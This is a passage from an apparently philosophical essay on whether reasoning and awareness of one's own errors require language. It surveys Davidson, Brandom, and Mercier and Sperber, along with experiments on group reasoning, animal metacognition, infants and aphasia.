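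He could reply that he means something less demanding, just an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. He regards surprise as the sign of this understanding, so Roskies looks for surprise in infants. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-olds watched an experimenter put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't require language.

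That conclusion is hasty if "surprise" is meant in Davidson's sense. An infant may look longer because what it sees doesn't match what it expected, without having any thought about its expectation. But this reply deprives Davidson of his best evidence. If an animal or infant can react to a mismatch without the concept of belief, the reaction no longer shows who has the concept, and the coin example no longer shows that believers need it. Glock, who takes several of Davidson's other arguments about animals seriously, calls the claim that belief requires the concept of belief "uncompelling". *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) finds Davidson's defence of the claim too compressed to be convincing and Fellows's additions unpersuasive.

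### Does the idea of error need a second speaker?

Even if beliefs don't require the concept of belief, Davidson might be right that people get the idea of being wrong only from talking to others. That would still matter, because Ana's discovery about the timetable depended on that idea.

Ludwig's hillside example also counts against this. A person who already has the concept of belief can apply it to their own past: two minutes ago they believed there was a man on the hillside, and now they know that was false. Memory gives them two views of the same thing, much as walking lets them see a tree from two places. Davidson's analogy needs a second viewpoint, but he never shows that it must belong to someone else.

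Ludwig adds that a thinker might recognise someone else's mistake without sharing a language with them. People do this when they see a dog barking up the wrong tree. But these people have language themselves, so the example shows only that the one who is mistaken doesn't need it. We need experiments to test whether an observer without language can represent another's mistake, such as those in which chimpanzees face a partner who disagrees.

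Roskies also identifies a circularity. The other person can show Ana that the world differs from her view of it only if she already takes that person to be part of the world rather than part of her view. She must therefore have some grasp of the distinction between the world and her view before the conversation begins. *Language and Thought* (2013) makes a related objection to Davidson's idea that thought and talk emerge together, arguing that people interpret nonlinguistic utterances before linguistic ones.

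In later papers, Davidson also used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. When Ana sees a cow, a chain of causes runs from the cow through the light to her eyes. Why is her thought about the cow and not about the light? Davidson answers that when two people react to the cow, the chains leading to their reactions meet there. Ludwig replies that the chains also meet in many other places. If two people watching the news both gasp, the common causes of their gasps include the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the event being reported. A second person does little to narrow down the possible causes, so the puzzle is no worse for a solitary creature than for a pair of speakers.

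Davidson therefore gives no good reason to deny that creatures without language have beliefs. He supports the claim that they can't have the idea of error with only a suggestive analogy.

### Brandom on giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives conversation a different role. Someone could train a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. A child may say the same word in the same circumstances, but Brandom thinks that only the child has made a claim. The child is committed to other claims, such as that the thing has a colour, and can't consistently add that it is green all over. Other people are entitled to ask how the child knows, and to rely on the claim themselves. For Brandom, understanding the word means being able to tell what follows from calling something red, what that rules out, and what would justify it.

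Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score of what everyone is committed to and entitled to say. When Ana says that the shop is shut, her flatmate notes the commitment. But the flatmate knows that Ana relied on an old timetable, and so doesn't consider her entitled to the claim, although Ana does. On this account, the difference between what someone believes and what is true first appears as a difference between two people's scores.

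Brandom's account of claims is plausible in many ways, but as an argument that reasoning needs language, it may settle the question by definition. If only a move in a conversation can count as a reason, then no crow or infant has reasons, however well it weighs evidence. It is also unclear how anyone could begin to take part in conversations where people give and ask for reasons. A person who keeps track of speakers' commitments must already be able to tell that one thing follows from another or conflicts with it. Brandom regards this ability as practical know-how, which is reasonable, but then a creature might have some of it without taking part in such conversations.

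The most useful part of Brandom's account for this debate concerns logical words. A person can go from "It's Monday" to "The shop is shut" without having a word for "if". Once they can say "If it's Monday, the shop is shut", the step becomes a claim that others can challenge. Logical words would then add a way for a community to examine its inferences as well as its conclusions, though this doesn't rule out other ways for a person to examine an inference.

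Brandom's account draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who regarded thoughts as modelled on speech. Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars considers only speech that people direct at themselves, and so neglects how people communicate with each other. Gauker proposes that basic communication rests on thinking in images, and that talk about meaning regulates that communication. If that is right, thinking came before conversation, which then let people hold one another to what they said.

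### Dutilh Novaes on deduction as dialogue

Catarina Dutilh Novaes makes a narrower claim in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2021). Deduction is reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, as in a mathematical proof. It is an odd practice because in everyday life people are content with conclusions that are very likely, and they don't usually reason from premises they think are false.

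These oddities make more sense if a proof is a conversation between two characters, whom Dutilh Novaes calls Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises for the sake of argument, whether or not they are true, and then tries to lead Skeptic to a conclusion. Skeptic looks for a counterexample at every step, so each step has to hold without exception. Each step also has to be small enough to follow, because Skeptic may ask why it holds. A mathematician working alone plays both characters.

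The claim that arguing and the idea of being wrong depend on talking with others is mainly about history and learning. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) summarises it as the view that reasoning began as an external practice and later became an internal one. This fits the history of proof, which developed among Greeks who were fond of public debate. It does not imply that a trained mathematician needs words when checking a step, and it has little bearing on forms of reasoning less strict than deduction, which make up most of the reasoning people do.

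### Did reason evolve for arguing?

Mercier and Sperber start by asking why humans reason at all, a question they think psychologists have neglected. On what Mercier (2016) calls the standard view, the purpose of reasoning is to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions. If so, it does this poorly, because people mostly look for reasons that support what they already think and are satisfied with weak ones.

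Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory explains this by giving reason a social purpose. Listeners can learn a great deal from others, but others may be mistaken or trying to mislead them. If listeners believed only people they already trusted, they would miss a lot. Arguments let a speaker persuade a listener who doesn't trust them, and let the listener accept a claim on its merits. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against their own view. They can also start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects, which is often easier than guessing the objections in advance. But the listener has to be careful. The theory therefore predicts that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding when they judge other people's.

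Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" for a specific kind of inference, which involves considering a reason as a reason for a conclusion, so their theory doesn't rule out that animals can draw inferences. Ana does something close to this when she examines her belief about the shop. But even if this ability evolved for arguing, it might work perfectly well when no one is arguing. People can use an ability for things it didn't evolve to do, as they do when they read.

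### Groups and the Wason selection task

The best-known evidence that people reason better together comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

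The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because the rule allows even numbers behind consonants too. Choosing the 4 is much the same mistake Ana made when she inferred from the dark windows that it was Monday.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the puzzle to students who worked either alone or in groups of five or six. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) reports that only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Later studies found smaller but still large differences. The same paper cites one in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups succeeded, and another in which 20% and 63% did.

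A group has more chances to solve the puzzle than an individual, so it should do better even if discussion improves no one's reasoning. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it, a group of five has about a 38% chance of including at least one solver (1 − 0.91⁵), and a group of six has about a 43% chance. Even if every solver convinced the rest of the group, the success rate would fall well short of 75%. Some groups must therefore have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone, and *Reasoning as a social competence* notes that groups sometimes outperform every one of their members.

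Moshman and Geil attribute the improvement to shared reasoning rather than imitation or pressure to conform. But the improvement may not require conversation. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced face-to-face discussion with auctions in which participants competed against each other. The participants learned as much about the task as people do in ordinary groups, and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu credit feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. The results show that people can improve each other's reasoning without exchanging arguments, but all the participants could speak, so the study doesn't show that creatures without language could do the same.

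### When groups do no better

Newer experiments from Argentina show where discussion fails to help. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. Half of the arguments were valid, and half of the conclusions were believable. One of the invalid arguments had a believable conclusion and ran roughly as follows:

- Nobody who writes for a living is an actress.
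- Some actresses are famous women.
- So there are writers who aren't famous women.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which would also be true if every writer were a famous woman. This kind of argument is a good test of Dutilh Novaes's idea, because a Skeptic should set aside what they know about writers and look for this counterexample.

Students working alone judged 68% of the valid arguments correctly, and groups of three to five judged 81% correctly. For invalid arguments, the figures were 74% alone and 70% in groups. The groups did significantly worse than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They accepted more arguments overall, which may explain part of their success with valid ones. Still, they were somewhat better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, accepting valid arguments 52 percentage points more often than invalid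 ones, compared with 43 points for individuals. The analysis counts every group member separately, although each group gave a joint answer, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if that many students had answered independently.

Massolo and Traversi looked more closely at how groups reached their decisions. They had 115 students judge the arguments alone, then in groups, then alone again. Average accuracy was 71% at first, 78% in groups and 76% afterward. When only one member of a group had started with the right answer, the group adopted it 27% of the time, and most of the failures involved invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When another 111 students judged arguments about abortion, accuracy rose from 67% alone to 77% in groups, but the groups tended to side with the majority. About 92% of these students supported abortion rights, so few groups can have had much real disagreement.

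Discussion seems to help when someone objects and can show the others why. If everyone likes the conclusion, nobody takes the role of Skeptic. In a later review, Moshman similarly says that groups can be more or less rational than their members, depending on how the group works. All of this is consistent with Mercier and Sperber's theory, which predicts careful judgement mainly when people disagree.

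### Judging one's own argument as if it were someone else's

Groups differ from individuals in many ways, so Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, wanted to keep the argument the same and change only who seemed to have made it. They gave 237 people recruited online five logic problems, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer to each problem and explained their choice. They then saw all the problems again, along with what they were told were other people's answers and explanations, and could change their minds.

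For one problem, Trouche and colleagues showed participants their own answer and explanation as if they were someone else's, and told them they had originally given a different answer. About 53% of participants later said they had noticed the swap. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were not rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

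To rule out the possibility that people just do better the second time they see a problem, Trouche and colleagues ran another experiment with 174 people, who gave a quick answer first and then wrote an argument for it. Writing the argument hardly helped. Most people kept their first answer, and they were about as likely to keep a wrong one as a right one. When participants saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, those who didn't notice rejected 58% of them, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

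The main weakness is that the results leave out about half of the participants. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that those who noticed the trick tended to be the better reasoners, so the rest may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. The design also helped anyone whose own answer was wrong, because they now saw the right answer presented as theirs. Some may have kept it because it looked right, not because they found a flaw in the argument against it.

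*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the general pattern. In two preregistered experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population, participants were more likely to recognise inconsistencies in other people's moral judgements than in their own. The reason is less clear. Participants spent longer on other people's judgements, as one would expect if they were lazy about their own, but the extra time accounted for only a fraction of the difference. Making people feel accountable to others had no effect.

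People can be critical of other people's arguments without judging them well. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people judged equally strong arguments much the same whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. Whether people agree with the conclusion seems to matter far more. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes research in which participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* lists a successful replication from 2024. These results are a problem for the idea that people are lazy about their own arguments but fair judges of everyone else's. A listener who disagrees may find real flaws but also reject good arguments.

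### What follows for people who reason alone

These experiments are good evidence that disagreement helps people find errors. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone needs language to do so. The students who tackled Wason's puzzle alone also had language, so comparing them with groups shows the effect of working with other people rather than the effect of language. People reasoning alone also find errors, though less often. Some of these students solved the puzzle, and people working alone in the Argentinian studies judged most arguments correctly.

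Trouche and colleagues' experiments even count against the need for a second speaker. Participants sitting alone at a computer found fault with their own arguments once they thought the arguments were someone else's. They needed some distance from their own conclusion, which a person might also get in other ways, such as by coming back to a problem after a week.

A defender of the social view can reply that these people had argued with others since childhood and had learned to play the role of a critic. That is quite possible, but it is a claim about how people learn to reason, which experiments on adults who grew up talking can't settle.

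## Can a creature without words tell when it may be mistaken?

Ana had a faint feeling that something was off before she noticed the date on her timetable. Nobody had disagreed with her, and she hadn't yet put her doubt into words. If animals that have never spoken to anyone can have such feelings and act on them, people don't need conversation to start catching their own errors, even if it helps later.

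Researchers can't ask an animal how sure it is, so they give it a way to act on its uncertainty. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, explains that a test of this requires a task the animal sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and a second option, such as skipping a question. The experimenter then checks whether the animal tends to skip the questions it would have got wrong.

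### The main experiments

The first animal to take such a test was Natua, a bottlenose dolphin, in a 1995 study by the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues. Natua heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was at 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower (1,200 to 2,099 Hz). A third paddle let him skip the tone and get an easy one instead. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reports that his answers switched from mostly "low" to mostly "high" at about 2,080 Hz, and that he skipped most often near 2,085 Hz. He also swam slowly and waggled his head on some trials. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated him most hesitant at the pitches he skipped most.

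In 2001, Hampton tested memory in rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. After the wait, but before the choices appeared, it could accept or decline the test. A right answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less desirable one. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

These forced tests help show whether the monkey declines because it has forgotten. Suppose it remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four. On forced tests, it will be right 62.5% of the time (50% from memory and a quarter of the other 50% by luck). On the tests it accepts, it will also score 62.5% if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines only when it has forgotten. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on accepted tests than on forced ones. They also declined more often after long waits, and they declined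 the great majority of tests when the experimenter had shown them no picture.

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) hid food in one of several opaque tubes and let chimpanzees and orangutans bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. The apes looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews later versions in which looking took more effort. In those versions, apes looked less when they already knew where the food was, but kept looking when they didn't.

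Most of these animals took many trials, so they could have learned which responses brought rewards. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided this problem by giving each of 120 rhesus monkeys a single decision. The monkeys tended to go to the right place if they had watched a person hide the food. If something had blocked their view, they tended to peer in from a central spot where they could check both hiding places.

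Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) had rhesus monkeys bet on their own answers. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory version of the test, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, the monkey bet by touching one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones. They had first learned to bet on perceptual tasks and then applied the skill to memory.

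### A model that skips hard questions without any doubt

A creature that never thinks about its own mind could produce some of these results. Imagine a simple artificial dolphin. Its hearing is slightly noisy, so the pitch it hears varies around the true pitch in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 Hz. It answers "low" if it hears a pitch below 2,070 Hz, answers "high" if it hears one above 2,090 Hz, and skips anything in between. It would then behave as follows:

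| True pitch | Answers "low" | Skips | Answers "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,040 Hz | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,060 Hz | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 2,070 Hz | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 2,080 Hz | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 2,100 Hz | 0% | 16% | 84% |

Like Natua, the artificial dolphin skips most where it has most trouble telling high from low. Skipping also makes it look as if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. Without the third paddle, it would answer "low" to any tone it heard as below 2,080 Hz, so it would be right about a 2,070 Hz tone 84% of the time. With the paddle, in 100 trials of that tone it answers "low" 50 times and "high" twice and skips the other 48, so about 96% of its answers are right. But its rule is only about pitch and does not represent its hearing, its accuracy or its chance of being wrong.

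An animal could learn this rule from rewards. Suppose a skip is worth three-quarters of a fish on average, because it takes time but leads to an easy tone. Near 2,080 Hz, either answer is right about half the time, so answering is worth only half a fish and the animal learns to skip. At 2,040 Hz, "low" nearly always earns a whole fish, so the animal learns to answer. The psychologist Mike Le Pelley (2012) argued that simple reinforcement learning explains animals' apparent uncertainty. In such models, as Smith and colleagues describe them, an animal has a tendency to make each response at each pitch, and rewards strengthen or weaken those tendencies.

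### Which results does the model explain?

The model explains the dolphin's skips well. It is also consistent with his hesitation, since an animal equally inclined to go left or right is likely to hesitate whether or not it knows that it is uncertain. Hampton suggests moving the test to new pitches, with 3,100 Hz as the high tone. The model would have to learn a new range in which to skip, but an animal that had learned to skip whenever it felt uncertain should skip the new hard tones at once.

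Smith and colleagues object that 2,085 Hz is too close to 2,100 Hz for any animal to recognise it as a separate, in-between tone and learn to skip it. This objection doesn't work against the model above. The artificial dolphin often mishears tones by 10 Hz or more, and its skips still peak at the boundary. It only needs a tendency to skip any tone that it hears as falling within a certain range.

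Other findings are harder to explain with the model, which treats skipping as just a third answer. In some experiments, monkeys got their rewards and penalties only after several trials, so they couldn't easily learn which pictures to skip, but they still skipped the hard ones. Subias and colleagues report that capuchin monkeys readily learned to give an "intermediate" response to pictures of medium density but rarely used an "uncertain" response, even when wrong answers brought penalties. If the uncertain response were just another category, they should have used it as readily as the intermediate one. But capuchins tolerate risk well, so they may have preferred to guess.

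Hampton's memory test is harder to explain with this model. No choices were on the screen when a monkey decided whether to take the test, and the pictures were new every day, so a rule about pictures can't explain why it declined. The model can still fit the results if the strength of the monkey's memory replaces pitch, so that the monkey declines whenever its memory is weak. But that rule is about something in the monkey's own mind. Smith and colleagues object that such a model would also fit a person who consciously knew that they were uncertain, so a good fit can't show that an animal lacks metacognition. That's fair, but for the same reason, the animal's good choices can't show that it consciously knows it is uncertain.

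The tube and betting experiments may have other explanations. An ape that knows where the food is may be too eager to grab it to look first, while an ape that doesn't know has no such urge competing with looking. Hampton calls this response competition. If it explained the results, apes should look less when the food is better, but they looked more, even when they had no need to. This counts against response competition, though Subias and colleagues point out that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food. When orangutans and gorillas had to decide whether to skip the memory test before it began, only one animal in each study still skipped when it should have. The evidence that apes can decline tests appropriately is therefore weaker than the evidence for rhesus monkeys.

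In the betting test, a monkey might bet low because it noticed that it took a long time to answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace found that slow answers went with errors and small bets. But in a later study that Subias and colleagues describe, monkeys used their response times to judge their confidence only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Other researchers temporarily switched off frontal areas and found that monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered just as well. This is hard to explain if the same simple process produces both the answer and the bet.

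Hampton concluded in 2009 that most results didn't require introspection, but in 2019 he wrote that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states, meaning that a monkey responds to information about its own memory that no observer could have. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though a monkey could use this information without thinking "I have forgotten".

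### Is a feeling of uncertainty a thought about a thought?

Joëlle Proust thinks an animal can monitor its own mind through feelings. A feeling of uncertainty can make a monkey decline a test even if the monkey has no concept of memory or knowledge. This is called procedural metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (Allritz et al., 2021) gives an example of a rule an animal might follow: if something is hard to remember, look for more information. The animal can act in accordance with the rule without representing it. In explicit metacognition, by contrast, a person judges that they don't know something, which requires the concept of knowing.

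Peter Carruthers accepts that animals have feelings in these experiments but denies that the feelings are about the animals' own minds. A monkey may feel anxious about a risky choice, and an ape may be curious about a tube, just as someone crossing a frozen pond may feel uneasy about the ice without thinking about their beliefs about it. The psychologist Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain.

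This evidence does not show that animals would need words to do more. Carruthers and Proust could agree about everything a monkey does in Hampton's experiment and still disagree about whether its feeling of uncertainty counts as metacognition.

Some evidence suggests that responding to uncertainty is more demanding than making an ordinary learned response. In a 2013 experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, two macaques judged whether boxes on a screen contained many or few dots of light, and could skip hard ones. When they had to remember something else at the same time, they skipped much less often but sorted the boxes as before. Skipping therefore seems to need working memory, the limited capacity to hold and use information for a short time. But this doesn't show that the macaques were thinking about their own thoughts, because working memory also helps solve problems that have nothing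 to do with one's own mind.

Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take a test of memory, so Bermúdez's remark that the best-known animal tests concern perception applies to the dolphin but not to them. He can still say that the monkeys declined the test without thinking about a thought. They certainly didn't have to consider reasons, as Ana did when she saw that her timetable was old. A monkey that bets low doesn't find out what is wrong with its answer. Chimpanzees come closer to doing so when they reconsider a choice after learning that their evidence was misleading.

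### Infants who ask for help

Human infants can respond to their uncertainty before they can describe it. *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) reports a study of 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On some trials, a curtain blocked the infant's view of the hiding, so the infant could only guess. Half of the infants had learned beforehand that their parent would push the correct box forward if they looked the parent in the eye. The other infants had not learned this, and their parents did not respond.

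When they pointed to a box, the infants who could ask for help chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those who couldn't. The two groups gave right answers on about the same share of all trials, but those who could ask for help gave fewer wrong ones. If they had just been more motivated because their parents were taking part, they should have given more right answers. Among the 21 infants who asked for help at least once in each condition, requests were more common when they hadn't seen the toy being hidden, and after longer delays.

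The infants probably didn't learn to ask for help through rewards, because each had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and they didn't ask more as the session went on. They may instead have turned to their parents whenever they couldn't think of an answer. Goupil and colleagues reply that infants in the other group also sometimes looked at their parents, but no more often on hard trials. This makes it less likely that the infants were just seeking comfort. But the other group had no reason to expect help, so the first group may still have simply looked at a helpful parent when no answer came to mind.

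Of the 40 infants who had learned to ask for help, 14 never asked. These 14 pointed correctly 56% of the time, the same as the group that couldn't ask, compared with 72% for the infants who did ask. Those who never asked tended to know fewer words, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and infants with smaller vocabularies may simply have had more trouble understanding the game.

Twenty-month-olds have some language, but few could say that they have forgotten where a toy is. According to *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, researchers who followed 64 American children found that they began to say things like "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months. By 22 months, a fifth of the children had turned up their palms to show that they didn't know something. Outside the laboratory, toddlers tried to get information or help from their caregivers about five times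 an hour, according to *Growing Communicators* (2026). Some of these requests may have had little to do with uncertainty, since a child can want help with a tight lid while knowing what to do.

### Children asked how sure they are

Children find it harder to say what they know than to act on it. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) gave three- and four-year-olds different amounts of information about what was in a box. The children were fairly good at taking their own ignorance into account when they could tell someone else about the contents, but they tended to overestimate their knowledge when the experimenters asked them directly whether they knew. We would expect this gap if acting on uncertainty and judging that one is uncertain are separate abilities. But the children may also have had trouble with the question,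 as they may in a spoken false-belief task.

Gardier and Geurten (2024) let even younger children, aged two and a half to four and a half, answer without speaking. The children took a memory test and then pointed to a picture of either a confident or a doubtful character to show how sure they were. They could also ask for a clue if they thought they had got an answer wrong. In *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*, Bernués and Jorba also use this study against Bermúdez, though they concede that the children may have talked to themselves aloud.

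The study suggests that children can report uncertainty without a well-developed inner voice. It's weaker evidence that they could do so without language, because the experimenters explained in words when to ask for a clue. A child might also match a feeling of uncertainty to the doubtful face without forming any thought about their answer. The pictures help young children do the task, but they also make it harder to tell which kind of metacognition the children are using.

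### People whose inner speech is impaired

Adults with aphasia have usually had decades of practice at judging how well they are doing, so studying them can show whether such judgements still depend on language. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) tested inner speech by asking participants to judge silently whether two words rhyme. People with aphasia did very badly.

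Langland-Hassan, Gauker and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech*, asked people with aphasia after a stroke to sort objects and to judge whether they had sorted them correctly. In the three kinds of trials, objects belonged together because they looked alike, because people find them in the same setting (a hammer and a nail), or because they were in the same more abstract category (a hammer and a paintbrush, which are both tools).

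The people with aphasia sorted the objects just as well as healthy adults of similar age and education on all three kinds of trials, but on the abstract trials they were less reliable at judging whether they had been right. This fits the idea that people use inner speech to check a judgement when they can't check it by looking at the objects or imagining a familiar scene. For example, someone might say "both tools" to themselves and then ask whether that was true.

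But the result doesn't show that people need inner speech to make such judgements, because the strokes may have separately damaged whatever people use to assess themselves on the harder trials. The trials on which the patients judged themselves normally show that people can assess some of their own answers explicitly despite severely impaired inner speech, though these patients still had some language.

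Noticing an error in time to correct it and accurately describing one's difficulties may also depend on partly different abilities. Dean and colleagues asked people with aphasia to rate their own difficulties and counted how often they corrected themselves while naming 40 items. The ratings were related to how well participants could produce words, and the corrections were related to how well they could understand words. Only the ratings were related to performance on a nonverbal test of planning and control. But all the errors were in language, so people who understood words poorly may have been unable to hear that a word was wrong.

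### Do people learn explicit metacognition from others?

Nicholas Shea, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues proposed in 2014 that explicit metacognition exists because people have to coordinate with each other. Many animals have a simpler form that helps them control their own behaviour. Humans can also tell others how sure they are, which helps a group decide whose judgement to trust. If Ana is almost certain that the shop opens at nine and her brother only vaguely remembers that it opens at ten, they will do better to go at nine. But this works only if they mean roughly the same thing by "almost certain".

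In a 2020 paper, Heyes and colleagues argued that cultural evolution, rather than genetic evolution, made human metacognition fit for its purpose. Their summary, which Bownds (2020) reprints in *The cultural origins of metacognition*, describes three skills that depend on cultural learning: telling apart the subtle cues that a thought or action is right, interpreting those cues, and communicating them to others. For example, a child who hesitates over a sum may hear a parent say, "You're not sure, are you? Try it again." The child could learn from this that hesitation is a sign of a likely mistake, and what people call it.

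*Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* gives conversation a large role in that evolution. A listener has to keep track of whether they have understood, and say something like "What?" if they haven't. This would give people constant practice at noticing and signalling gaps in their understanding. The paper suggests that these abilities spread through genes, cultural learning or, most likely, both.

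The cultural account fits the findings that young children can act on their ignorance before they can report it accurately, and that infants turned to their parents strategically only after learning that this would work. But children might report their ignorance poorly for other reasons, such as slowly developing memory and attention. The animal experiments also limit what culture can explain, because monkeys can respond to a weak memory without having learned from their community what one feels like. Experimenters usually had to train the monkeys to use buttons and symbols, but those in Rosati and Santos's study looked for missing food without such training.

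Heyes and colleagues' proposal is about how people acquire explicit metacognition, so it doesn't imply that adults need words every time they judge how sure they are. Cultural learning doesn't have to involve language either. A child can learn to turn up their palms by copying other people, and can learn from a parent's frown that an answer was wrong. Deaf children whose families can't sign have many chances to learn in these ways. If they learned to judge their own certainty as well as other children do, that would be evidence against the idea that people have to learn this through talk, but they might still have learned it from other people in some other way.

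## Can apes and infants draw inferences and weigh evidence?

A monkey unsure where its food is can look again, but sometimes it could work out the answer instead. In 2004, the psychologist Josep Call let great apes choose between two upturned cups, one with food under it. Apes that saw that one cup was empty tended to choose the other. Researchers have since found the same ability in monkeys, dogs, several birds and children as young as 23 months (Jones and Call, 2025, *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*).

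Logicians call this inference the disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B. Ana uses it when she finds no milk in the fridge and concludes the milk must still be in her shopping bag. If apes reason this way, they have something like "or" and "not" without having words for them. That would matter for the claim about generality, since "or" and "not" apply to every subject.

An ape that sees one cup is empty could find the food without any logic, by avoiding that cup and taking whatever is left. Call tested this by hiding food under one of a pair of cups while a third cup stood untouched. He then removed one of the pair and let the apes choose between the other two cups. They preferred the removed cup's partner if the removed cup was empty, but had no preference if it held the food, so they were doing more than avoiding an empty cup.

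An ape could also treat the cups as two separate possibilities, "maybe here" and "maybe there". After ruling out one cup, it would try the other without realising that the food must be there. Or it might guess where the food is, treat the guess as a fact, and guess again if it is wrong.

### The four-cup test

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) designed a harder test to separate these explanations. An experimenter hides one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then shows the child that one cup is empty. The empty cup's partner must have a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance of having one.

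| What the child does | How often she picks the partner cup |
|---|---|
| Treats each remaining cup as a separate "maybe" | One time in three |
| Guesses where each sticker is and treats the guesses as facts | Half the time |
| Reasons with "or" and "not" | Nearly always |

The middle figure arises because the guesser ends up sure of two cups. She is sure of the partner cup, which she either guessed at first or turned to when her first guess failed, and of the cup she guessed in the second pair. Since both seem certain to her, she picks either one.

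Children aged three and over chose the partner cup more often than chance, but those aged two and a half did not. In Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob argues that the younger children may still have the logical concepts. Keeping track of two hidden stickers while competing against an adult may have been too much for them. Carey agreed that the failure alone doesn't show that they lack the concepts.

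Later experiments haven't settled when children can do this. In a modified version by Gautam and colleagues, children aged two and a half to three did as well as five-year-olds had in earlier studies. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues replicated that result in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, but found that the same changes didn't help with a simpler three-container test. *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism* (Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea, 2024) reports that children of two and a half could pass the four-cup test when the experimenter used spoken negation. The words may have supplied a missing concept or just made the clue clearer.

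Animals have had mixed results. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2019) describes a parrot that passed versions of the test, but it had spent years learning English labels, which may have helped. Jones and Call describe a study of olive baboons, which had no such training. The baboons lifted one cup themselves and then chose again. Only four of the nine passed the preliminary tests. After finding an empty cup, three of those four chose its partner more often than chance, and two did so more often than a guesser would.

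In another version of the test, the first cup does contain food. The animal should then switch to the other pair, because each pair has only one piece. The three successful baboons performed at chance on these trials. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees in Uganda, which switched correctly 85% of the time. But after seeing an empty cup, they chose its partner only 48% of the time. A guesser would score about 100% and 50%, so the chimpanzees may well have been guessing.

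Jones and Call gave both versions to 19 apes from four species. When the experimenter revealed the first cup, the apes switched pairs 60% of the time if it was empty and 69% if it had food, while random choice would give 67% in both cases. A five-year-old orangutan did far better when she could choose the first cup herself. She switched 8% of the time after finding nothing and 89% after finding food. But when Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces of food in the same pair, so that she should have stayed after finding food, she often switched anyway, so she may have learned a fixed habit. Jones and Call conclude that great apes cannot pass this form of the test, though they note that it involves many difficult trials for small rewards.

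### What infants expect to see

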